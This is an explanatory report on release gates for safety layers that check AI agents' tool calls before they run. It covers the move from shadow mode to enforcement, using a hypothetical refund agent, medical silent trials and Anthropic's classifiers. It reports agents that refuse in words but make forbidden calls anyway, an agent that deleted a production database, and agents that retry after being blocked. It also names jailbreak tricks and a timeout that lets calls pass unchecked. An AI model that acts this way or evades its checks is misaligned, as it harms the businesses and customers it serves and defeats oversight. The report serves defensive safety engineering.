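# Release gates for AI safety layers: when a research-grade component may move from shadow mode to production

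## What does a release gate decide?

A release gate is a decision point with stated criteria that a component must meet before it gains more authority or reaches more users. For an AI safety layer, that authority is the power to stop an AI agent from acting.

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, which are functions that let it look up an order, send a payment, change a record or run a command on a computer. The model writes a tool call, which names the function and supplies its arguments, and ordinary software then runs it. A safety layer is a component outside the agent that checks each proposed call before it runs and can allow it, block it or refer it to a person. In March, AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a commercial safety layer that intercepts an agent's requests to its tools and checks each one against a set of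 rules. A customer's security or compliance staff can write these rules without touching the agent's code.

One reason to put the check outside the agent is that a model's words are a poor guide to its actions. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) put six leading models into simulated jobs in six regulated fields, including finance and law, and tried to talk them into forbidden tool calls. Some models refused in their written reply but made the forbidden call anyway. This happened 219 times even when models had standing instructions to verify authorization before calling any tool, as they did in about a third of the study's 17,420 runs.

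A release gate decides whether a safety layer may move from shadow mode, where its verdicts on real activity are only recorded, to enforcing mode, where they take effect. No agreed standard governs this move, and much of the directly relevant evidence comes from company reports and single-author preprints published in 2026.

### One refund in two modes

The rest of this report uses the example of a hypothetical online shop whose customer-service agent issues refunds and edits customer records. The agent proposes 2,000 actions a day. The shop has placed a safety layer in front of the agent's tools and has so far run it only in shadow mode.

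The shop's figures are invented, but the risks are realistic. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested a guard for tool-using agents, including on simulated customer-service tasks. Its judge flagged 9.7% of episodes run with no guard. An episode is a whole task with several calls, so this is not a rate per action. Of the calls the guard stopped, 338 would have changed something without the customer's confirmation, and 268 would have acted on a resource the customer did not own.

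Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The agent finds an order and proposes a refund of $80. Before the payment tool runs, the surrounding software sends the proposal to the layer, along with enough context to judge it. In its preview documentation for Copilot Studio, a product for building agents, Microsoft lists what that context contains: the recent conversation, the outputs of earlier tools, the identities of the agent and the user, the tool's proposed inputs, and the agent's reasoning for choosing that tool. The layer finds that the order belongs to a different customer, so its verdict is to block the refund.

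In shadow mode, the safety layer logs its verdict on the kettle refund, but the $80 is still paid. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes this arrangement for single rules. The system evaluates a rule against live requests and logs the result without changing the outcome. It also counts the requests whose outcome the rule would have changed, which would include the kettle refund. Somebody at the shop may read the entry the next morning and try to recover the money. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) calls after-the-fact checking "purely detective" and points out that it cannot satisfy regulations that demand prevention. The paper is describing a checker that reads logs after the agent has acted, but the same limit applies to a shadow-mode verdict, which may arrive before the refund is paid but doesn't stop it.

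In enforcing mode, the same verdict stops the payment. In Microsoft's design, the agent stops processing immediately and the user gets a notice of the block. The guard in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) can instead send the agent corrective feedback and let it try again. If the retries run out, the guard blocks the call permanently and sends a person an alert with the full history. A wrong verdict could end the customer's whole request under Microsoft's design but delay it by only a few seconds under the other.

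The agent also receives different information in the two modes. Cartagena and Teixeira's observing mode left the prompts, tool descriptions and tool responses unchanged, so the model had no sign that it was being monitored. Their enforcing mode returned a denial message for each blocked call. These messages had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls. Enforcement still reduced leaks of personal data in all six models, because it blocked calls and removed personal data from what the tools returned.

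### Misses, false blocks and the base rate

A miss is a harmful action that the layer allows, and the miss rate is the share of harmful actions that are misses. A false block is an acceptable action that the layer blocks or, in shadow mode, would have blocked, and the false-block rate is the share of acceptable actions that are false blocks. Moving to enforcing mode changes what happens only to actions the layer would stop, so misses go through in both modes. A miss may do more damage after release if staff drop their own checks because they trust the layer.

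Reducing one of the two errors tends to increase the other. Many layers assign a score and block whatever scores above a threshold. AWS warns that setting the threshold too low blocks legitimate requests, while setting it too high may let threats through. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes the same trade-off for runtime policies in general, where stricter policies reduce catastrophic risk but may block harmless edge cases.

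The effect of an error rate in daily use depends on the base rate, the share of proposed actions that are harmful. Suppose that one in 200 of the shop's 2,000 daily proposed actions is harmful, or 10 a day. A layer with a miss rate of 20% would stop 8 of them and allow 2. With a false-block rate of 1%, it would also stop about 20 of the 1,990 acceptable actions, so only 8 of its roughly 28 daily blocks would be correct. If harmful actions were ten times rarer, the same layer would still make about 20 false blocks a day but would catch, on average, fewer than one harmful action.

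### When the layer itself fails

Sometimes the layer gives no verdict because it has crashed, lost its connection or run too slowly. In that case, a layer that fails open lets actions pass, while one that fails closed stops them.

Microsoft's preview fails open by default, so if no decision reaches the agent within one second, the tool runs as planned. Administrators can choose to block the call instead. The default keeps the agent working, but anybody able to slow the checker past one second could get a call through unchecked. By contrast, *Governed MCP* (2026), a design for a gateway between agents and their tools, denies every tool call across the system until a failed checking engine recovers. Under that rule, a fault in the shop's layer would halt harmless order lookups as well as refunds.

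Cloudflare, which relays and filters traffic for other organizations' websites, has published detailed accounts of the damage such faults cause. One of its protective components scores each web request for the likelihood that a bot sent it. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) describes how a data file for that component doubled in size, exceeded a limit in the software that read it, and crashed the proxy that carried customers' traffic. Visitors saw error pages for about three hours before most traffic recovered. An older version of the proxy kept running with the same file but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers with rules against bots would have blocked many real visitors.

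The choice between failing open and failing closed doesn't cover the older proxy's behaviour, because the component kept running but gave wrong answers. *Governed MCP* acknowledges the same gap in its own design. Its fail-closed rule applies only when an engine is unavailable, so it needs separate defences against an engine that returns confident but wrong answers.

After the outage, Cloudflare changed its systems to fall back where possible on the last configuration that worked, which it calls failing stale. Where none exists, it chooses between failing open and failing closed based on whether reduced function is better than no service. It chose to fail open for bot scoring. A shop might reasonably decide separately for each action, letting order lookups pass during a fault and holding refunds until the safety layer returns.

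Shadow mode gives only partial protection against this kind of failure. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) describes a firewall rule that the company released in "simulate" mode, which runs a rule on live traffic without blocking anything. The rule still had to run, and an inefficient search pattern in it used up the processors that handled web traffic across Cloudflare's network. The service went down for 27 minutes.

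### The parts of a gate

That firewall rule had passed its tests, which checked that the rules blocked attacks and let ordinary requests through but did not measure runaway processor use. Once the tests passed, the release software began sending the rule out worldwide. An ordinary software test checks whether code behaves as specified on given inputs. Test results are part of the evidence for a release gate, which decides whether a component may now do something it could not do before.

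A release gate needs a claim, criteria for judging it, evidence, and someone who can refuse the release. The shop's claim might be that the layer is fit to enforce its verdicts on refunds of up to $200 in English-language chats. The criteria would be numerical limits on the miss rate, the false-block rate and the time taken for each verdict, all set before anyone has seen the results. Evidence could come from the shadow-mode log, deliberate attacks and a rehearsed crash of the layer. A named person or group then decides. If they refuse, the layer stays in shadow mode or goes back to its developers.

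*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) defines a gate strictly, as a suite of acceptance tests that developers write before the feature it covers. The gate must test a specific claim that a measurement could disprove and run as code that returns pass or fail, and passing it must not break any earlier gate. Fixing the target in advance stops developers from adjusting it to fit what they built. The only record of the method in use so far is Soni's report on Soni's own software. A fully automatic gate also checks only what somebody thought to put into code, and Cloudflare's engineers had not thought of processor use.

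In *Beyond Code Generation*, a review of evidence on AI coding agents, Bhati (2026) argues that a high score on a public benchmark "is not a release-readiness certificate". A benchmark usually covers only the work from a well-formed task to passing a hidden set of tests, while a company has to start from incomplete requirements and continue through security review, deployment, monitoring and maintenance. Bhati also describes a ladder of reliability gates, which he labels as a proposal.

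Developers use "gate" both for a layer's verdict on a single action and for a check on whether a component can be released, which causes some confusion. AANA, a software project that wraps agents in a pre-action check, calls the part that routes each proposed action an "alignment gate". Its production plan also has a "tuning gate", which fails a release if a component's risk settings are missing or too weak. Soni's paper also uses the word in both senses. In the shop, the first kind of gate would check actions 2,000 times a day, while the second might run a few times a year to decide whether the first kind's verdicts take effect. "Release gate" here always means the second kind.

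### The costs of releasing too early and too late

Releasing a component early risks false blocks and outages before anyone knows how common they are. It can also make people think they are better protected than they are. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), one developer's case study of rules for coding agents, describes a guard against a command that discards unsaved work. The guard checked for the dangerous words directly after the program's name, so it missed any version of the command with an option in between.

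Delaying the release of a safety layer can also cause harm. In April 2026, according to Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company*, a coding agent at PocketOS, which supplies software to car-rental businesses, deleted the company's production database and its backups in nine seconds. PocketOS recovered the data two days later. A layer in shadow mode could have recorded the deletion, but nobody would have read the entry in time to stop it.

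In an older case from computer security, a detector worked but had no power to act. The retailer Target had a system that could delete malicious software on detection. MPR News' *How Target blew the data breach* (2014), drawing on reporting by Businessweek, relates that Target's security team had turned automatic deletion off, which a security chief at another firm using the product called not unusual. The system raised alerts, but the theft went ahead and affected up to 110 million customers, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). Businessweek's view that the system could have stopped the breach without human help is a journalist's reconstruction and hard to prove, but it describes the position of any operator who leaves a capable layer in shadow mode permanently.

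Simple arithmetic can set the two costs against each other. Write p for the base rate, m for the miss rate and f for the false-block rate. Let H be the average cost of a harmful action and B the average cost of a false block. Counting only these, enforcement beats shadow mode when

p(1 − m)H > (1 − p)fB.

With the shop's illustrative figures, the left side is 0.004H and the right side is about 0.01B, so enforcement is worthwhile if a harmful action costs at least two and a half times as much as a false block. If only one action in 2,000 is harmful, it must cost about 25 times as much. A wrongly paid $80 refund may not meet that threshold, while the loss of a customer's records probably would, so enforcement may be worthwhile for some of the agent's tools and not others. The formula leaves out outages and the staff time needed for referrals. It also counts every blocked harmful action as a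 harm avoided, though the agent may try another route.

Under the same assumptions, ninety days in shadow mode would let through 720 harmful actions that the layer had correctly flagged, while ninety days of enforcement would stop about 1,800 pieces of legitimate work. The shop cannot yet tell whether either number is right, because it does not know p, m or f on the day it installs the layer. At most, it has error rates from the developers' own tests, which involved other businesses' customers and tools.

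## When is a safety component research-grade?

"Research-grade" has no standard definition for AI safety components, and related terms are also unsettled. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) found that publications use "maturity", "readiness" and "assurance" for schemes that assess quite different things, from a single agent to a whole company. *RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026) adds that some existing AI readiness scales are hard to compare directly.

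In this report, a component is research-grade if it has worked under its developers' test conditions but there isn't enough evidence to rely on it in a stated real use. It is production-grade if there is enough evidence to rely on it for that use, within stated limits. Both terms describe the evidence for a particular use, so a shop's safety layer could be production-grade for refunds of up to $200 and research-grade for deleting customer records.

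Developers and vendors also use such labels to describe the software's technical maturity, the support its maker promises, and its legal status. A component can score well on one of these and badly on another.

AgentStripes, a rating scheme for released agents, rates the maturity of 40 capabilities, such as preventing a run from continuing forever, on a scale from 0 to 3. It separately grades the evidence for each, from documentation up to independent testing. Naik and colleagues applied it to 30 public agents using only their code and documentation. This limited each agent to at most two of the seven "stripes", because higher levels require the safety behaviours to appear in actual runs. When the language models that served as judges saw the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 results stayed the same, but only 11 of 22 did when the evidence shown to them changed. The scheme comes from a company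 whose researchers revised the rules after seeing the first results, and nobody has yet validated its levels.

Like the high benchmark scores Bhati warns about, governance paperwork alone cannot make an unsafe agent ready, according to *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026).

The label "research preview" mostly describes what the maker promises customers, who should expect faults and changes. There is no agreed test for using the label, and a preview can have better evidence behind it than a finished product with a support contract. The label also doesn't limit how many people can use the product. OpenAI used it for the public launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic has used it for features of Claude Code, its coding agent.

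### Levels based on data and effects

AANA, the pre-action check described earlier, is a small open-source project, so its readiness levels have no authority outside it. They are still useful because each level specifies what data a component may use and what effects it may have.

| Level | Data | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Demo | Synthetic examples only | None |
| Pilot | Synthetic or public data, or a narrow set of redacted real data | Preferably none, with the layer in shadow mode or only giving advice |
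| Production | Real data that the operator has authorized | The layer may block live actions or redirect them |

The shop's layer falls between the pilot and production levels. It has no effect on refunds, which fits the pilot level, but it reads full customer conversations and order records, which only the production level allows. Running the layer in shadow mode removes the risk of false blocks but not the privacy risk.

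AANA's developers call their current version "production-candidate", but the same document lists what they have not established. Some of their tests use small sets of prepared cases, and they have not measured the layer's speed under production traffic. They also don't claim that it is proven for payments or deletions without separate authorization controls, so by their own account the shop couldn't rely on it alone for refunds. The project's certification command always reports that the software is not production-certified, even if the operator supplies the requested outside evidence. People at the organization that will use the software make that decision.

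*CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents in large companies, bases its levels on the agent's authority instead. At level 1, an agent can only retrieve and summarize information. At level 2, it can prepare actions that a person must approve, and at level 3 it can carry out limited actions on its own. Level 4 covers whole approved workflows and requires rules that software enforces while the agent runs. A safety layer in shadow mode would therefore also limit the level the agent could reach. The shop's agent could not reach level 4 until something could stop its refunds.

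### Technology readiness levels

Engineers have a much older scale for the same problem, the technology readiness levels that NASA first described in the 1980s. The US Government Accountability Office's *Technology Readiness Levels* notes that other organizations have since adapted them. According to NASA's *Technology Assessment/Insertion*, assigning a level means determining what has been demonstrated and under what conditions.

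The usual scale for technology readiness has nine levels. In the National Academies' *Definitions of Technology Readiness Levels*, a component at level 4 has worked in a laboratory, and one at level 5 in a "relevant environment". A prototype reaches level 7 by working in the environment where it will operate. Level 8 requires a completed system that has passed its qualification tests, and level 9 requires a record of successful missions.

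For the shop, the developers' own tests would count as roughly level 4 or 5, and a good period in shadow mode on live chats as level 7 or 8. Level 9 requires real operation, so no component could pass a release gate that required level 9 before enforcement.

*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) adapted the scale to software that learns from data. At level 1, code is "research-caliber", written for quick experiments and sometimes deliberately left untested. Code becomes prototype-caliber at level 3, real data from the intended use becomes essential at level 4, and code becomes product-caliber at level 6. Shadow mode appears only at level 8, just before the decision to deploy. A layer in shadow mode may therefore already have product-caliber code and still be research-grade, because nobody yet knows how it performs in the shop.

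A good test score is also not enough to earn a high level on the scale. Lavin and colleagues give a sample record card for a system that examines brain tissue. The system classifies five main brain cancers with an accuracy above 97%, but it is rated level 4. According to the card, a human expert must remain involved, nobody has validated the system for other diseases, and it assumes images from exactly the same sensor as the training images.

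Readiness levels fit a safety layer less well than a spacecraft in one respect, because the layer has adversaries. People who want a fraudulent refund will study it for weaknesses, and they may create conditions that no earlier demonstration covered.

### Anthropic's "production-grade" classifiers

Anthropic has documented how one safety component, Constitutional Classifiers, went from a prototype to a system that its researchers call production-grade. These models screen conversations with Claude, the company's language model, for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They do not screen tool actions. Anthropic writes a "constitution" of allowed and forbidden content, uses Claude to generate examples of both, and trains the classifiers on those examples.

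Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that 183 people attacked for an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets past the safeguards on many forbidden questions. This was strong evidence of robustness, but the prototype wasn't practical as a product because it refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power. A revised version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated attacks from 86% to 4.4% and needed 23.7% more computing power. In a week-long public trial in February 2025, one participant found a universal jailbreak.

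Three months later, Anthropic put the classifiers into live use when it released Claude Opus 4, as it announced in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The company had not determined that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but it judged imperfect protection to be better than waiting. It wrote that it expected people to discover new jailbreaks, which it planned to detect and fix.

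*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) identified two weaknesses in the previous design, which examined questions and answers separately. Attackers could scatter a forbidden request through a block of code, or have the model refer to dangerous chemicals as "food flavorings". The new version reads each answer together with the question.

The system works in two stages. A linear probe, which is a calculation on the model's internal activity that takes very little computing power, screens every exchange while the model is writing. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a second classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines both scores in nearly equal parts. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. A false alarm from the probe uses some computing power but doesn't cause a refusal, so the probe can be oversensitive.

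Anthropic ran the system in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5's production traffic from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026. It flagged 0.05% of queries, against a reported 0.38% for the earlier system. The two figures are not comparable, although *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the difference as an 87% drop. The 0.38% was an increase in refusals over an unguarded model in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and it was not statistically significant. In their own comparison of systems, Cunningham and colleagues give the previous generation a refusal rate of 0.073% on production traffic, which would make the drop about a third. The 0.05% is also a share of all queries, including harmful ones, so it sets an upper limit on false blocks but does not measure how many harmful queries the system missed.

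The final system's reported 40-fold cut in compute is measured against the team's own intermediate design, which used 50% more compute than the previous generation. Compared with the previous generation, the cut is still large, at about 29-fold.

Evidence about misses came from people paid to attack the system. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, they found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. None found a universal jailbreak. Attackers had found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the previous generation. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four, so finding only one is encouraging but could be luck.

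The label "production-grade" has also covered more than one design. A different abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, on the ICLR website, applies it to a two-stage version without the probe. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert attackers outside the paid program found universal jailbreaks for that version, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. The paper's main text gives no numerical threshold for the label, which reflects the researchers' judgment of the extensive evidence they report.

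Some of their criteria carry over to a layer that judges tool actions. The shop would also want to know how much live traffic its layer flags, what each verdict costs and how long skilled attackers take to get past it. But the numbers do not carry over. A layer that flagged 0.05% of the shop's 2,000 daily actions would flag one a day, so if 10 were harmful, it would miss at least nine.

The focus on universal jailbreaks suits weapons, because somebody building one needs a long series of answers, but it suits refund fraud less well, because a thief needs only one refund. A layer for tool actions also needs facts from outside the conversation, since the kettle refund looked harmless until the layer checked who owned the order. The probe needs access to the model's internal activity, which a shop that rents its model from another company usually won't have.

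### Research under the EU AI Act

Whether a component counts as research can also determine which legal rules apply. As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act has two research exclusions. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, but testing in real-world conditions remains subject to the Act. The EU amended the Act in 2026, so an operator relying on either exclusion should check the current consolidated text.

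The shop's layer would not qualify under Article 2(6), because its purpose is to protect a business. Article 2(8) is less clear. The 2024 text defines testing in real-world conditions as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data and assess whether the system conforms to the Act. The cautious reading is that shadow mode on live activity meets this definition, so it falls under the exception and the Act applies. A trial on live customer chats is temporary and takes place outside a laboratory, and the definition has no exemption for tests whose results nobody acts on. The shop could argue that a layer meant to stop actions isn't serving its purpose while its verdicts have no effect, or that it is measuring error rates and not legal conformity.

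This may change little for a refund checker, which is probably not one of the high-risk systems that carry the Act's heaviest duties, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. A layer that judged an agent's decisions about job applicants might be high-risk. Article 60 would then require an approved testing plan and, in most cases, the informed consent of the people affected.

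If the shop bought its layer from a vendor, the product is already on the market, so Article 2(8) cannot cover it, even if the layer runs in shadow mode or the vendor calls it a research preview. A layer that consists entirely of human-written rules may not count as an AI system under the Act. Data-protection law applies to the customers' chats in every case.

### Two hard cases

Suppose a vendor has proved mathematically that its rule engine always returns the verdict its rules imply, but nobody has run the engine with the shop's agent and order database. Under NASA's guidance for a similar case, a system with a successful flight record drops from level 9 to level 5, at least at first, when it moves into a different architecture and environment. Further analysis may raise it to level 6 or 7 if the new setting is close enough to the old one. NASA and Lavin et al. both also rate a whole system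 at the level of its least mature part.

By the same reasoning, the shop's layer is research-grade, even though its core is proved correct. If the order database lists the wrong owner, the engine will apply its rule correctly and still let the wrong refund through. The proof still saves work, because the shop can skip testing how the engine evaluates rules and concentrate on the information it receives.

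The other case is a free safety filter with millions of users, whose maker will try to fix faults but guarantees neither accuracy nor continued service. Wide use produces evidence mostly about crashes and false blocks, because users notice those and complain. The filter gives no warning when it misses something harmful, so years of wide use may reveal very little about the miss rate.

If careful tests have measured what the filter misses in work like the shop's, it can be production-grade for that work despite the weak promise. The shop then has to provide the missing support itself by staying on the tested version and having staff who can respond when the filter fails. This is harder if the filter runs on the maker's computers and the maker can change it without notice. Under Lavin and colleagues' proposed scale, any change to a deployed component sends it back to level 7 or lower for new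 integration tests, but the shop can follow that rule only if it knows about the change.

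## What can a period in shadow mode show?

Thirty days in shadow mode would give the shop 60,000 verdicts on its own agent's actions. If the error rates assumed earlier are right, about 840 of these would be blocks, few enough for staff to check each one against the order record.

Those checks give the shop a false-block rate for its own traffic, which no outside test can provide. They may also reveal mismatches between the layer's decisions and existing practice, which reviewers look for in *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), a design for controlling company agents with fixed rules. If the shop's staff have always refunded postage on late parcels, against the written policy, the layer will flag many refunds that staff consider normal. The manager can then change the rule or the habit before any customer is affected.

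Shadow mode can also measure delay and computing cost if the layer processes all live traffic. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a framework for filtering users' requests and agents' answers, tests new policies on a sample of live traffic. A sample costs less and is enough to estimate false blocks, but it may not show whether the layer can keep up during the busiest hour of a sale.

Misses are harder to measure, because the log records a missed fraud as an ordinary allowed action. Under the earlier assumptions, the layer would allow about 1,970 actions a day, 2 of them harmful. A reviewer who read 100 randomly chosen allowed actions a day would find a miss about every ten days. Complaints and disputed payments would reveal others later.

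### Silent trials in medicine

Hospitals test medical AI in much the same way and call it a silent trial. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for running such trials in pathology, defines a silent trial as one in which a frozen model makes predictions on live clinical data and clinicians cannot see the predictions. It cites a review that found 75 such trials in 16 countries.

A silent trial can expose a fault that has little to do with the model's judgment. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which swollen kidneys in infants have an obstruction that will need surgery. In the developers' test, the model had a 90% chance of scoring a randomly chosen obstructed kidney above an unobstructed one. In a silent trial of 523 kidneys in 2020, that figure fell to 50%, no better than guessing. The model called every kidney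 obstructed at its working threshold, and a safety layer with the same fault would block everything.

The infants in the trial were younger than those in the training data, and the obstruction was more often on the right. The researchers adjusted the model for age and side, but this barely helped. Most of the problem came from the file format, because the model had learned from JPEG files and the trial supplied PNG files. After the researchers converted the images, the figure rose to 85%.

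They then retrained the model with the trial's data included and ran a second silent trial on new patients. The retrained model reached 91%, but it still flagged nearly half of the unobstructed kidneys, partly because the researchers had set the threshold to miss as few obstructed ones as possible. The second trial was necessary because they had used the first trial's data to fix the model. If the shop changes its layer after reading a month of shadow results, it likewise needs new results for the changed version.

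The clinicians in Toronto could not see the predictions, so the predictions could not influence whom they sent for surgery. The shop should likewise hide the layer's verdicts from the reviewers who label its log, and give them a mixture of blocked and allowed actions. Reviewers who know that the layer blocked a refund may be more likely to call the refund fraudulent.

A second hospital study, *From prediction to practice* (McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues, 2026), continued past the silent phase. The team built a model to predict which outpatients would miss MRI appointments at the University Hospital of Zurich and ran it silently for 13 months on 5,882 appointments. The chance that it scored a missed appointment above a kept one fell from 65% to 61%, partly because the hospital's mix of appointments had changed. The lack of a recorded reason for an appointment had been the model's most useful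 predictor, and such appointments became much rarer. The silent phase also let the team rehearse the whole process, from extracting the data to passing predictions to staff.

The hospital then used the predictions for nine months. Staff telephoned 274 high-risk patients and did not call 460 others. Of the patients they telephoned, 21.9% missed their appointments, against 22.0% of the others. Nobody could have predicted this from the silent phase, because staff made no calls during it. Part of the explanation is that only 158 patients answered. Those who did were more likely to attend than those who didn't, but people who answer the phone may be more likely to keep appointments anyway. The comparison also wasn't fully random, because on days without calls every high-risk patient went into the group that wasn't called.

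*AI as an intervention* makes the same distinction for medical AI in general. A silent trial can measure how a model behaves under real conditions, but finding out whether patients do better requires a study in which the model affects their care. Still, the leader of a project on silent trials wants hospitals to be required to run one before adopting an AI tool, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

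### Passive and interactive tests of driving

Reminder calls are a weak intervention. A block is stronger, and its effects depend on how the agent and the customer respond. Researchers on automated driving have studied a similar problem by comparing two kinds of test. In an open-loop test, software proposes a path for a car, and the test scores the path against a recording of real traffic. In a closed-loop test, the software drives a simulated car, and each decision changes the situation it faces next. Shadow mode resembles the open-loop test because the layer's output doesn't affect what the agent does.

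*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for eight driving systems that had taken both an open-loop and a closed-loop test. The open-loop test scored a four-second path proposed by each system while the other cars followed their recorded routes. In the closed-loop test, each system drove 220 short routes among cars that reacted to it. The two rankings agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order. An older open-loop measure, the distance between the proposed path and the human driver's, had no reliable relation to closed-loop results in a separate set of seven systems.

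Even the better measure put some systems in the wrong order. SafeDrive had the best open-loop scores of the eight for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a safe time gap from other cars, but it came fifth in the closed-loop test. Wang and colleagues at Bosch blame excessive caution, which led to penalties for driving too slowly. Their own data make this doubtful, because two of the systems that moved ahead of SafeDrive in the closed-loop test had made less progress than it did in the open-loop test. Wang and colleagues also write that the scoring rules used for this comparison report slow driving separately instead of deducting points for it from the main score.

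The evidence for the reversal is stronger than the evidence for its explanation. SafeDrive finished seven points behind the fourth-place system, while closed-loop scores vary by about five points between runs of the same system. But the comparison covers only eight systems, and the two tests differ in more than whether traffic reacts. One uses recordings from real roads, and the other runs entirely in a simulator.

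Wang and colleagues identify limits of open-loop testing that better scoring can reduce but not remove. If a car cuts in front of another in an open-loop test, the second car keeps to its recorded route, so the manoeuvre may look safe when a real driver would have braked or swerved. An overcautious car can also look better than it is, because the test doesn't include the deadlock that its caution would cause. Each test covers only four seconds, which is too short for small errors to build up as they might over a whole journey.

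Interactive tests have biases of their own. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) introduced a benchmark on which systems that had learned from human drivers did well in open-loop tests but struggled in closed-loop ones. A simple rule-based system got the best closed-loop scores, but the simulated traffic followed similar rules, which may have given that system an unfair advantage. The shop would have the same problem if it tested its layer on simulated customers who responded to a refused refund as its programmers expected.

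Tesla runs new driving software silently in customers' cars. *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a way of collecting data. More than 200 triggers detect likely errors in the software's predictions, and Tesla uses those cases for retraining. Ullrich and colleagues write that moving from silent testing to actual driving requires a separate safety argument, and that Tesla had published no details of one.

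### What an agent does after a block

The kettle refund appears in the shadow log as one flagged action, but in enforcing mode the agent may try again after being blocked. The guard in *LEANGUARD* blocked 271 calls by one small model, but these covered only 141 distinct actions, or about 1.9 attempts per action. This fell to 1.4 when the guard explained what was missing. If the shop's agent retried as often as that model did without explanations, 28 flagged actions a day would become about 53 blocked calls.

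Explanations also helped agents recover, for example by asking the customer for confirmation and then repeating the call. Across five models, the share of denied actions followed by a recovery rose from 5.5% to 9.1%, though some of the others were rightly blocked. Task success rose slightly, from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could have been chance. A shadow log contains none of these figures, because every call in it succeeded.

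Blocking a call can also leave an agent stuck. *MENTOR* (2026) describes agents that repeated a forbidden call, or tried others, until they ran out of steps. In one flight-booking run, the guard blocked all 50 calls, including read-only searches, and returned the same reason each time, even when that reason was wrong.

The layer itself may behave differently in the two modes. MENTOR examined a guard whose judge, a language model, could see the calls an agent had completed but not the ones the guard had blocked. In shadow mode every call runs, so such a judge would see the kettle refund in the agent's history and take it into account when judging the next action. In enforcing mode, the refund would be missing. After the first call the guard would have blocked, the shadow verdicts therefore apply to a conversation that enforcement would have changed.

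People change their behaviour too. An honest customer may rephrase a refused request or give up and telephone, while a thief learns something about what the layer allows. *VeriWeave Govern* warns that reviewers who receive too many referrals may approve cases mechanically and that teams may bypass the layer altogether. The shop can use its shadow log to estimate the number of referrals, but not how carefully staff will review them when they are busy.

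### A checker that stayed quiet

Shadow mode also does not test the part of the software that acts on a verdict. Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, gives a candid account of what can go wrong there. Wu, an independent researcher, runs an agent system that writes digests and analyses for its user. In an earlier study of the system's silent failures, people reading its output discovered about 70% of them, while thousands of automated tests kept passing. Wu worried most about output that was fluent but false. In one case, the system received error pages and wrote an analysis of a "platform crisis" that did not exist.

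Wu built an observer to catch such text. Once a day, it applies five fixed checks to the system's output for signs such as error codes in the prose, weak sources described with great certainty, and filler repeated several times. If a check fires, a language model examines the text and must support any problem it reports with an exact quote. The observer doesn't block anything. In shadow mode, its verdicts appear in a separate part of a daily report. In enforcing mode, they also count towards the system's quality scores and can alert a person.

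Wu labelled 24 past incidents by whether they had left any text for the observer to read, to find out how much it could catch. Three were fully within its scope, five were partly within it, and the other 16 were outside it because they involved faults such as a program that failed silently. Similar labels would be useful to the shop, because its layer monitors only tool calls and cannot catch an agent that promises a refund in words or an employee who pays one by hand.

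The offline test used the five fixed checks without the language model:

| Test material | Result |
|---|---|
| Known failures from past incidents | 6 of 6 caught |
| Legitimate texts | 0 of 4 flagged |
| Failures of a new kind | 0 of 4 caught |

Wu also disabled the check that catches each known failure and confirmed that the failure then got through, a sensible precaution because the system had once run 67 checks for months that checked nothing. But Wu had designed the checks from those same failures, so the perfect score shows only that the observer detects failures it was built to detect. The new failures included an invented conference acceptance, which contains no telltale wording. Wu hopes that the language model will catch such cases, but by default it reads a text only after one of the fixed checks has fired, so it would not have read these four.

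On its first run with live data, on June 29, the observer raised a false alarm. The check for repeated filler fired on star ratings, which about ten sources repeat for good reason. In enforcing mode this would have happened every day. Wu corrected the check on June 29, and the official shadow period began the next day. None of the five checks fired during the 26 days it lasted.

### Criteria fixed before the data

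The person deciding whether to switch the observer to enforcing mode was the person who had built it. Wu therefore borrowed a practice from experimental science, pre-registration, in which researchers commit themselves to their criteria before they look at the data. The observer had to meet all three of these:

- No systematic false alarm remained uncorrected.
- The observer had made at least one confirmed catch, or its shadow period had passed without any verdicts.
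- It cost almost nothing on days when it found nothing, which meant close to zero calls to the language model.

On July 24, Wu checked the results against the criteria and decided to switch. The observer had raised no alarms, so it passed the second criterion without catching anything. Wu argues that a checker with no false alarms adds no noise when it is switched on, even if its value is unproven. Wu also argues that waiting indefinitely for a catch would be a bias, and that useful defences on the same system had already stalled in permanent shadow mode because people were too cautious.

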